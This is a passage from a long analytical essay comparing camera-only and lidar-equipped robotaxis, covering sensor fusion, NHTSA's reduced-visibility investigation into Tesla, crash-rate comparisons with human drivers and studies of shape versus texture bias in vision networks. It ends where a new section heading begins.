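In a talk reported in August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agreed with Tesla that people prove it possible to drive with eyes alone. He called cameras "a very reasonable way to go" for roughly matching human performance or for building driver assistance. But he objects to relying on them for something far safer than a person. In remarks quoted by CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO*, he said weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

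Made-up numbers can illustrate his point. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles and a camera-only car has 4.5. Better software could prevent 4 of the car's crashes, but the other 0.5 happen because the cameras never captured the necessary information. If engineers halve the software mistakes every year, the total falls to 2.5, then 1.5, then 1.0, then 0.75. The car becomes safer than human drivers in the second year, but its crash rate can never fall below 0.5, so it can never be more than four times as safe as they are. If lidar and radar cut the crashes caused by missing information to 0.1, the limit would be twenty times.

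The disagreement is therefore about the size of that remainder, and Dolgov gave no figure. He is also describing a competitor's product. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company had published its ten lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to self-driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) adds that the standards Waymo wants others to meet would also favour Waymo, which has done years of testing.

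A fair test would run the same software, retrained for each set of sensors, on the same streets with and without lidar. No independent test of that kind appears to be public. Comparing Waymo's fleet with Tesla's can't replace one, because the two also differ in software, maps, streets and supervision. Waymo has experimented with EMMA, a model that uses neither lidar nor radar. According to Fortune (2025), the company said EMMA helped detect objects, but listed the missing sensors among the obstacles to letting it drive on its own. EMMA also needed a lot of computing power and could process only a few frames at a time, so its limits can't be attributed to its sensors alone.

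Opinion outside the two companies is cautious. Webull reports that Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, thought it would be very hard to make camera-only cars safer than human drivers in the near term, but that it might happen eventually. All of Uber's self-driving partners were combining cameras with lidar, so he too had a commercial interest in the question.

The sensors alone don't determine the remainder either, because a car can drive more slowly to be safer. A driver who can't see through fog slows down or stops, and a camera-only car could do the same. It might then be just as safe as a Waymo but complete fewer journeys. But Musk's colleagues can't use the human example to show more than this, because people crash, and Tesla's stated aim is a car that, in Elluswamy's words, "doesn't need to crash ever".

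Tesla's best answer to Dolgov is that its equipment costs less. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. Cheaper cars reach more people and collect more training data. They could also prevent more crashes in total. At the human rate assumed earlier, 2 crashes per million miles, taxis that are 90 per cent safer and replace 100 million miles of human driving would prevent 180 crashes. Cars that are only 50 per cent safer but replace a billion miles would prevent 1,000.

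This argument is serious, and supporters of the outcome view should find it attractive. But it works only if the cheaper cars are safer than the drivers they replace, and it weakens as lidar gets cheaper. A lidar unit cost more than $75,000 in 2007, while its successors cost about $500 by 2020. Miller cites industry projections that a full set of sensors may add only $2,000 to $3,000 to the cost of a car by 2030.

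Tesla's automated driving is still mostly supervised. Musk said in December 2026 that Full Self-Driving had 1.7 million paying customers. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that its newest software improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. That rate measures how often a supervisor has to step in, not how often a car without one would crash.

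### Can an extra sensor make a car less safe?

Musk made the stronger claim in August 2025, in response to Khosrowshahi's remarks. "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", he wrote in a post that Teslarati reproduces. He asked which sensors the car should rely on if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, and said this problem was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. That was wrong, as Electrek (2025) pointed out, because Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with its employees as passengers.

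His question still has some merit, because adding a sensor can make a car's estimates worse. Suppose a camera estimates distances with a typical error of 1 metre and a poor radar with an error of 4 metres. If the software simply averages the two estimates, the typical error is about 2.1 metres, roughly twice that of the camera alone.

The fault is in the averaging, though. Software that knows how reliable each sensor is can weight each estimate by one over the square of its error. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the combined error σ is then:

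1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

With errors of 1 metre for the camera and 4 metres for the radar, the combined error σ is 0.97 metres. The poor radar now helps a little, and a good one would help a lot. An extra sensor does harm when engineers misjudge how far to trust it, which can happen because a sensor's reliability changes with the weather.

Disagreement over whether an object exists is harder to resolve. A coarse radar may detect a metal sign above the road and place it in the car's path, while the camera shows a clear lane. The car will startle the driver behind if it brakes for every such echo, but the radar is useless if the car ignores them all. Miller writes that Tesla once gave its radar hard overrides over the rest of the system, which would have made false echoes especially troublesome. Tesla may well have improved its cars by switching that radar off, but its experience doesn't show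 that a sharper radar, or lidar, would do harm in a system designed around it.

Musk may have privately accepted that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, but thought no radar then available was good enough. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, repeats this claim from a report by Electrek, so the evidence is third-hand. If the report is accurate, his real complaint was about the radars on the market.

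Musk's question about conflicting sensors also applies to cameras. Tesla's eight cameras have overlapping views and can produce conflicting images when one has dirt on its lens, but Musk doesn't propose using only one camera. A driver who hears a siren but sees no ambulance slows down and looks around, without having to choose between her ears and her eyes.

Published accounts conflict on whether Tesla itself still follows Musk's advice. Miller writes that the company quietly brought radar back in late 2023 and fed its signals into the driving network. The primary sources contradict him. Musk referred in his 2025 post to radars that Tesla had turned off, and Elluswamy's 2026 list of the network's inputs includes no radar. In March 2026 NHTSA described Full Self-Driving as relying "exclusively on vision-based cameras" and their software. Some cars may contain a radar unit, but on this evidence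 the system doesn't use it to drive.

### Glare, fog and dust

Critics of camera-only driving often cite two fatal crashes in Florida, in May 2016 and March 2019. In each, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, hit the side of a white lorry trailer crossing a highway. Miller says that the National Transportation Safety Board found that the vision system had failed to pick out the trailer against a bright sky.

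Even if his summary of the board's findings is right, the crashes are poor evidence against relying on cameras alone, because Teslas of those years also had radar. Fortune (2016) described the system Tesla announced in October 2016 as using both cameras and radar, and the company began to drop radar only in mid-2021. The crashes do suggest that a second kind of sensor is not a sufficient safeguard. They also involved driver assistance, so a person was supposed to be watching the road.

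A federal investigation bears more directly on cameras. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which Full Self-Driving was in use and sun glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). By then the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another.

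The alleged defect is in software that Tesla added when it moved to cameras alone, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, this software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

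Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data had kept it from consistently identifying such crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

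Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't show that the system is worse than a human driver in fog, because nobody has published how many miles it drove in such conditions, and people crash in them too. The cases do suggest a weakness in the third premise that resolution and frame rates don't measure. A driver who can't see usually knows it and slows down, but if NHTSA is right, Tesla's software sometimes lost its view of the road without detecting the loss.

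In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and it asked for tests of photon counting. The answers, if they become public, would provide some of the measurements that the argument between Musk and Dolgov lacks. NHTSA also asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of vision alone. The document's contents aren't public.

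NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the driver's warning for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It quotes Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and asks whether that matches what the system can do. A driver who believed the statement would have less reason to take over in fog.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The investigation was still open after a Tesla struck a police car in California on 13 October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

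The inquiry covers driver assistance, where even a late warning reaches someone who can brake. A Cybercab has no driver to warn, so its software has to recognise when the cameras can no longer make out the road, and then slow down or pull over. Miller describes a Waymo that found a safe place to stop in dense San Francisco fog and suspended the trip.

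## What do crash records show, and how many miles does it take?

Federal files list 797 Waymo crashes in one six-month period, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), but these are spread across a fleet of about 4,000 cars. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the company's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the number per mile fell. To judge cars by results, as the outcome view does, we have to divide crashes by miles and then find human drivers to compare them with, which is harder.

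### Building a fair comparison

Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers are comparable only if they count the same thing. American police recorded about 5.93 million crashes in 2022, but 10.53 million crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. Over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that comes to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A self-driving car company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make its fleet look nearly twice as dangerous relative to human drivers, as Waymo explains in the notes to its safety data.

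A fair comparison also has to count the same kinds of crash for human drivers and self-driving cars. Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it causes an injury or more than $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. But until June 2025 it required companies with self-driving cars to report any contact at all. One company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Researchers can either add an estimate of the unreported human crashes or exclude the self-driving cars' trivial ones.

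Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a company could look safe just by driving in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drove there.

The human benchmark, the crash rate against which self-driving cars are compared, normally includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may reasonably want to compare them with the drivers already on its roads. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs a stricter benchmark, which companies can only approximate with a mathematical model of an attentive driver.

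The benchmark also includes older cars, and Infobae mentions critics who think that comparing new Waymos with an average fleet mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. However, a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury insurance claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than those built between 2018 and 2021. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference, though Waymo helped to write the study.

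### What the insurers' institute found

The most detailed outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these, leaving 736, because the car was not driving itself, was not on a public road or had not really crashed.

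For each of the 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They counted any crash that set off an airbag, and generally left out those where someone complained of pain but walked away. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, or all three discussed it. They judged 159 crashes, or 22 per cent, to be reportable, including doubtful cases.

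Of the companies in the study, only Waymo had published full driverless mileage for those years, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its driverless cars drove about 50 million miles and accounted for 64 of the 159 crashes, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas and years was 4.06. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

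| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The IIHS press release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4 per cent for Austin. Neither figure means much, because each rests on only two crashes. One fewer would have put Waymo 48 per cent below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55 per cent above. The San Francisco result is firmer but still imprecise. If we treat the human rate as exact, 25 crashes in 16 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4 to 58 per cent below it.

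The result also depends heavily on which crashes the researchers counted. If they had included all 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, or 83 per cent above the human rate. Counting only the 25 they felt sure about would have given a rate of 0.5, or 88 per cent below the human rate. Anyone who divides the raw federal reports by mileage is making the first comparison, which is unfair because the Waymo count includes damage as minor as scratched bumpers, while the human count includes only crashes that people chose to report.

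Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement by looking for mentions of the police in the reports. Police were mentioned in 68 per cent of the crashes they had called reportable, 42 per cent of the doubtful ones and 16 per cent of the rest. They conclude that, if anything, they probably counted too many Waymo crashes. That may go too far, because those percentages imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Correcting an error of that size would raise Waymo's rate a little but leave it far below the human one.

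Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, though that figure is based on only two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40 per cent less often than they ran into the back of each other's cars, with an uncertainty interval from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often. These figures show no sign that robotaxis' cautious driving leads to more rear-end collisions. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo does better or worse than human drivers around them.

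### Waymo's own figures

As of late November, Waymo's latest data ran to the end of June 2026. By then its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was also 82 per cent below the benchmark, and the rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95 per cent below.

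Waymo shows its 95 per cent intervals as bars on charts, but readers can roughly reconstruct them from its published totals. The totals imply about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024, so the reduction probably lies between 79 and 85 per cent. They imply 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Because 3 is a small number, the interval is wider, from 85 to 99 per cent.

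These intervals account for chance, but not for a badly chosen benchmark. Waymo raises its injury benchmark to correct for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent.

The choice of streets matters more, at least in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles across the whole urban area, including Oakland, or about 1.9 after the same correction. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two sources agree almost exactly once corrected, so the gap probably comes mostly from Waymo's weighting towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Measured against 1.9, Waymo's injury crash rate would be 64 per cent below that of human drivers instead of 90 per cent. The weighting is sensible,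 because a taxi in the city centre shouldn't be compared with a commuter in a suburb. But Waymo designed the weighting used to judge its own cars, so it would be useful for outside researchers to repeat it.

Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how the cars deal with construction sites, according to *Data* (2026), an article on Tucson.com. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was properly parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either. It doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities it covers has much snow.

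### The critics' case

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) collected objections from several academics. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, points out that Waymos have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways from the comparison only partly corrects for this. In the IIHS study, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads limited to 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has human mileage broken down by speed limit, so neither IIHS nor Waymo could correct for the difference.

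Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that empty taxis lower Waymo's injury count because they have nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The effect shows up in the IIHS sample, where 81 per cent of the 31 empty Waymos were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55 per cent of the occupied ones. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

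Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants to know how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that its remote assistance follows industry practice. How often staff help matters most to anyone who uses the crash record as evidence about machine perception, because people may have interpreted some of the confusing scenes for the software. It may not matter to a passenger, as long as the car didn't crash.

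A tougher human benchmark is worth testing because it could change the verdict. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's professional ride-hail drivers. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs, though Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall. The newsletter Changing Lanes notes that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case, which suggests that Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes. If so, allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, a range too wide to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than the drivers'.

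Zipper also argues that safer taxis could still lead to more deaths if people travel more by car. At Waymo's injury rate, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before total injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train ride adds a car to the road without removing one.

### How many crash-free miles are enough?

A fleet that has never had a certain kind of crash may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough. Suppose its true rate is r crashes per mile, and that each mile carries the same small risk regardless of what happened before. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is:

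P = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To rule out a rate of r with 95 per cent confidence, we need a clean record so long that a fleet with that rate would achieve it no more than one time in twenty. So e^(−rn) must be 0.05 or less, which means that rn must be at least the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. Rounded, the rule is:

n ≥ 3/r

The rarer the event, the longer the fleet has to drive.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
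|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash (IIHS) | 4.06 | 0.74 million |
| Injury crash (Waymo's benchmark) | 3.77 | 0.80 million |
| Airbag crash (Waymo's benchmark) | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or worse (Waymo's benchmark) | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (national rate) | 0.0126 | 238 million |

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this kind of reasoning influential with *Driving to Safety* (2016). Zipper quotes its conclusion that the cars would need "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions". The larger numbers are for harder questions than the one in the table, such as whether a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. If human drivers would have caused 100 deaths over some distance, chance moves the count by about 20 either way, so a fleet that is 20 per cent safer is hard to distinguish from one that is no safer. At the national rate,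 100 deaths would be expected over about 8 billion miles.

Waymo's cars have passed 238 million miles, and some have been in fatal crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, describes two. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a traffic light, one of them a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and was hit by another car. According to *Data*, the federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 contain no other death. By Waymo's definitions, both fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones.

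Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by September 2025 by two deaths. The result, one death per 63.5 million miles, looks worse than the American average of one per 80 million. This comparison repeats the mistake about crashes and vehicles, because the American figure divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, including all those in the same crash. The Argument calculates that a human driver is involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which is slightly more often than Waymo. Koopman's method gives each vehicle a share of the death, one-seventh in the seven-car crash and one-third in the other. Waymo's shares add up to 0.47 of a death, or one death per 270 million miles.

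Two fatal crashes are too few for the choice of method to matter much. The rule for zero events also works for two if 3 is replaced with 6.3. Using The Argument's figure for human drivers, Waymo would need to reach about 353 million miles without a third fatal crash to rule out the human rate. Human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 14 per cent chance of being in two or fewer. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw a conclusion about deaths. Koopman thinks it will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo added 50 million miles between its last two data releases, so at that pace it would take about 35 more releases to get there.

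The Argument says we needn't wait, because a fleet with far fewer injuries and airbag crashes will very probably have fewer deaths. That is likely, and safety researchers often use common events to judge a risk too rare to measure. But the inference assumes that fatal crashes are more severe versions of the crashes that injure people. A driving system could avoid hundreds of ordinary collisions and still have an unusual fault that appears only at high speed.

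### Tesla's much shorter record

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* calculated one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles driven, and compared that with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver. Fortune (2026) put Tesla's rate at eight times that of human drivers.

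Both multiples are unreliable. Tesla had to report small bumps to NHTSA that a human driver would never report, and the same kind of count makes Waymo look worse than people. A cruder but fairer comparison is between Tesla's 17.5 incidents per million miles and the 7.4 that Teoh and colleagues' data give for driverless Waymos before they discarded minor incidents. Tesla's rate is still more than twice as high, even though NHTSA had relaxed its reporting rule by the time of Tesla's incidents. But Tesla's mileage is an estimate, and monitors sat in the cars for most of those miles. They prevented an unknown number of crashes, so the cars alone might have done worse. Tesla also blacked out its descriptions of the crashes. In December 2025, it changed its report of a July 2025 crash, which had listed only property damage, to say that someone had gone to hospital.

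The monitors then began to leave the cars. In July 2026 Elluswamy told investors that the fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* reports. He took this as proof that a car can drive safely with "just cameras". By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without an incident rule out only rates above 7.9 incidents per million miles. Drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so they would have about a one-in-five chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. Elluswamy also didn't define "notable", and he excluded cases where another vehicle had hit a stationary Tesla.

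Tesla's safety report of October 2026, summarised in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), is much better evidence. Between 22 January and 18 October the cars drove 3.1 million miles with no employee aboard, and Tesla counts no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance. If those estimates are right, a fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of avoiding every injury crash, about a 1 in 60 chance of avoiding every airbag crash, and a 59 per cent chance of hitting no pedestrians or cyclists. The absence of pedestrian and cyclist collisions is therefore almost no evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

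Unlike Waymo, Tesla counts an injury only if its car made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and an occupant of the third vehicle went to hospital. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25, which counts crashes regardless of who hit whom. If Tesla's benchmark does the same, the comparison favours Tesla. But even if only half of the human crashes belonged in the benchmark, the chance of a clean record would be about 1 per cent.

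If Tesla's figures are accurate, it has therefore produced evidence that its driverless cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Tesla can't yet show that its cars match Waymo's. Three million miles without an injury rule out rates above roughly one per million miles, but Tesla's rate could still be higher than Waymo's 0.67.

The report also breaks down the miles by driving conditions, and only 113,000 were in rain. At Tesla's estimated rate for human drivers, people would have had about a third of one injury crash in that distance, or somewhat more if rain makes driving riskier. The rain miles are too few to show how the camera-only taxi in the Austin downpour compares with a human driver.

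The federal files show some of what the zeros leave out. By the autumn they held 43 reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes, up from 22 in July, with a median speed of 1 mph just before the crash, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written partly with AI. Four of the eight Cybercab crashes happened in the Austin taxi service, and none hurt anyone. In two, another vehicle hit a stationary Cybercab. In the third, a Cybercab with a monitor aboard drove into a large pothole full of water. In the fourth, a Cybercab with a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb.

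The pothole and kerb incidents are more relevant here than the rear-end collision, because the car may have misjudged the shape of the ground. But planning software could also have sent the car over a kerb that its cameras had detected. The other four Cybercabs had steering wheels and test drivers. One hit a car at 53 mph in Philadelphia, and two others were in crashes that caused minor injuries. Tesla's 3.1 million miles don't include this testing.

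Tesla's published figures for customers who use its driver assistance can't show how safely the cars drive unsupervised, because each car has a person watching the road. Tesla also warns that unreported crashes and different reporting rules may raise or lower the average for human drivers. On 2 December 2026 the company claimed 10 million autonomous miles for its robotaxis, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether that total included supervised miles.

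### Comparing the two fleets

Even if Tesla's injury rate eventually settled at twice Waymo's, Tesla's lack of lidar might not be the cause, because differences in streets alone could produce a larger gap. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, though they perceive the road with the same senses in both cities. The fleets also differ in software, maps, speeds, weather and hours of service, and the two companies may call on remote staff at different rates. They report their crashes differently too. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for comparing the companies' safety claims.

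Equal crash rates wouldn't prove that lidar adds nothing, either. Tesla could match Waymo by keeping to easier streets or driving more slowly, and Waymo's lidar might still be preventing crashes that cameras would not. We also can't judge from a car's sensors how well its software will handle an emergency. Cruise's cars had lidar too, but in October 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had thrown her into its path.

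Better data would narrow the possibilities. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and place, and to say whether anyone was supervising the car. Researchers could then compare fleets on the same streets in the same months, though they would still be comparing whole systems rather than their parts.

### New software, old record

The rule of three assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. Koopman suggests that they "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a flawed release could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. Liu also doubts that it makes sense to judge a company by the combined record of versions 1.0 to 3.0.

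Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles, as researchers often do when they study a safety technology that several manufacturers have built in different ways. Waymo also notes that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown quickly. This helps if the software has been improving steadily, but the pooled figure could still hide a bad release. If new software doubled Waymo's injury crash rate, the cars would have about seven injury crashes over 5 million miles instead of three or four. The pooled reduction would fall only from 82.1 per cent to 81.8, so Waymo's website would still show 82.

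If Waymo restarted its mileage count with a new software release, it would soon have enough data on common crashes. Human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes in those 5 million miles. If the new release had seven, that would be enough to show that it was still safer than human drivers, but not enough to show for certain that it was worse than the old release. Serious crashes would take longer, since even a release that had none would need 14 million miles. That is less than a third of the mileage Waymo added between its last two data releases.

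To establish a statistical record on deaths, a release would have to drive almost five times that distance, 238 million miles, without a fatal crash. Waymo would probably have replaced it long before then, so trust in a new version has to rest partly on tests before release and partly on how much of the old software it keeps. Waymo says it tests each version against set criteria before carrying passengers. In December 2025 it nonetheless recalled software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Cummings suspected a faulty update, which Waymo did not directly address.

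## How differently do machines see, and does making them more human help?

Crash records show how often a car crashes, but not what its software relies on to recognise a pedestrian. Vision scientists study that kind of question by showing people and neural networks the same pictures and comparing their answers. Most of the networks in these studies name objects in photographs and aren't used for driving. The results suggest how a car's perception may differ from a driver's, but they can't show how often those differences cause a crash.

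### Shape and texture

In a well-known picture, a cat has the skin of an elephant. People still call it a cat, but a widely used network called ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" as its most likely answer. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such pictures with software that paints one object's texture onto another's shape. They showed people each picture for 0.3 seconds and asked them to pick one of 16 categories, without telling them whether to go by shape or texture. Across all their experiments, they collected 48,560 answers from 97 people.

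When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1 per cent of the time, and three other networks between 17 and 43 per cent. All four were convolutional networks (CNNs), which build their answer from small patches of the picture.

Ordinary training does little to make such a network learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches 9 pixels across. On normal photographs, its top five guesses from 1,000 possible labels still included the right one 70 per cent of the time.

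On the road, this could matter when something has an unusual surface. Suppose a lorry has a life-size photograph of a forest on its side. A driver would recognise the lorry from its outline and wheels, but a network that relied on texture might classify it as trees. Lidar would give the car another way to avoid the lorry, because it would detect a large flat surface ahead whatever was printed on it.

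Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the software spread the new texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape to use. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of visual information at a time instead of presenting two that conflict. If a network recognises objects mainly by texture, smoothing the texture away should greatly reduce its accuracy. Cutting the picture into tiles and shuffling them should reduce it less, because each tile keeps its texture. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on the same 800 photographs. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and three of the networks kept. CLIP is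 a network trained on captioned pictures.

| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, newer training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut into 9 tiles and shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Cut into 36 tiles and shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when pictures were smoothed and nearly three-quarters when they were cut into 36 tiles. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on local shape, meaning parts such as an ear or a wheel, which the cuts break up. With better training, the same design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy in the tile test, and CLIP came close to people in every row. The tile test is also flawed, because cutting adds edges that no real object has, and some newer training methods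 blank out parts of pictures, which may have prepared the networks for it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original mixed pictures are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose among all the labels they had learned, they named the shape correctly in 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. The usual score counts only correct answers, so a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures scores the same as one that gets 80 and 20. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), scores also shifted towards shape when the researchers removed the background texture without changing the object's outline.

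When the parts of an object are out of place, older networks lose far more accuracy than people do, though some newer ones lose about as much as people. This difference is better supported than the claim that people see shapes and networks see textures, which is too simple.

### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

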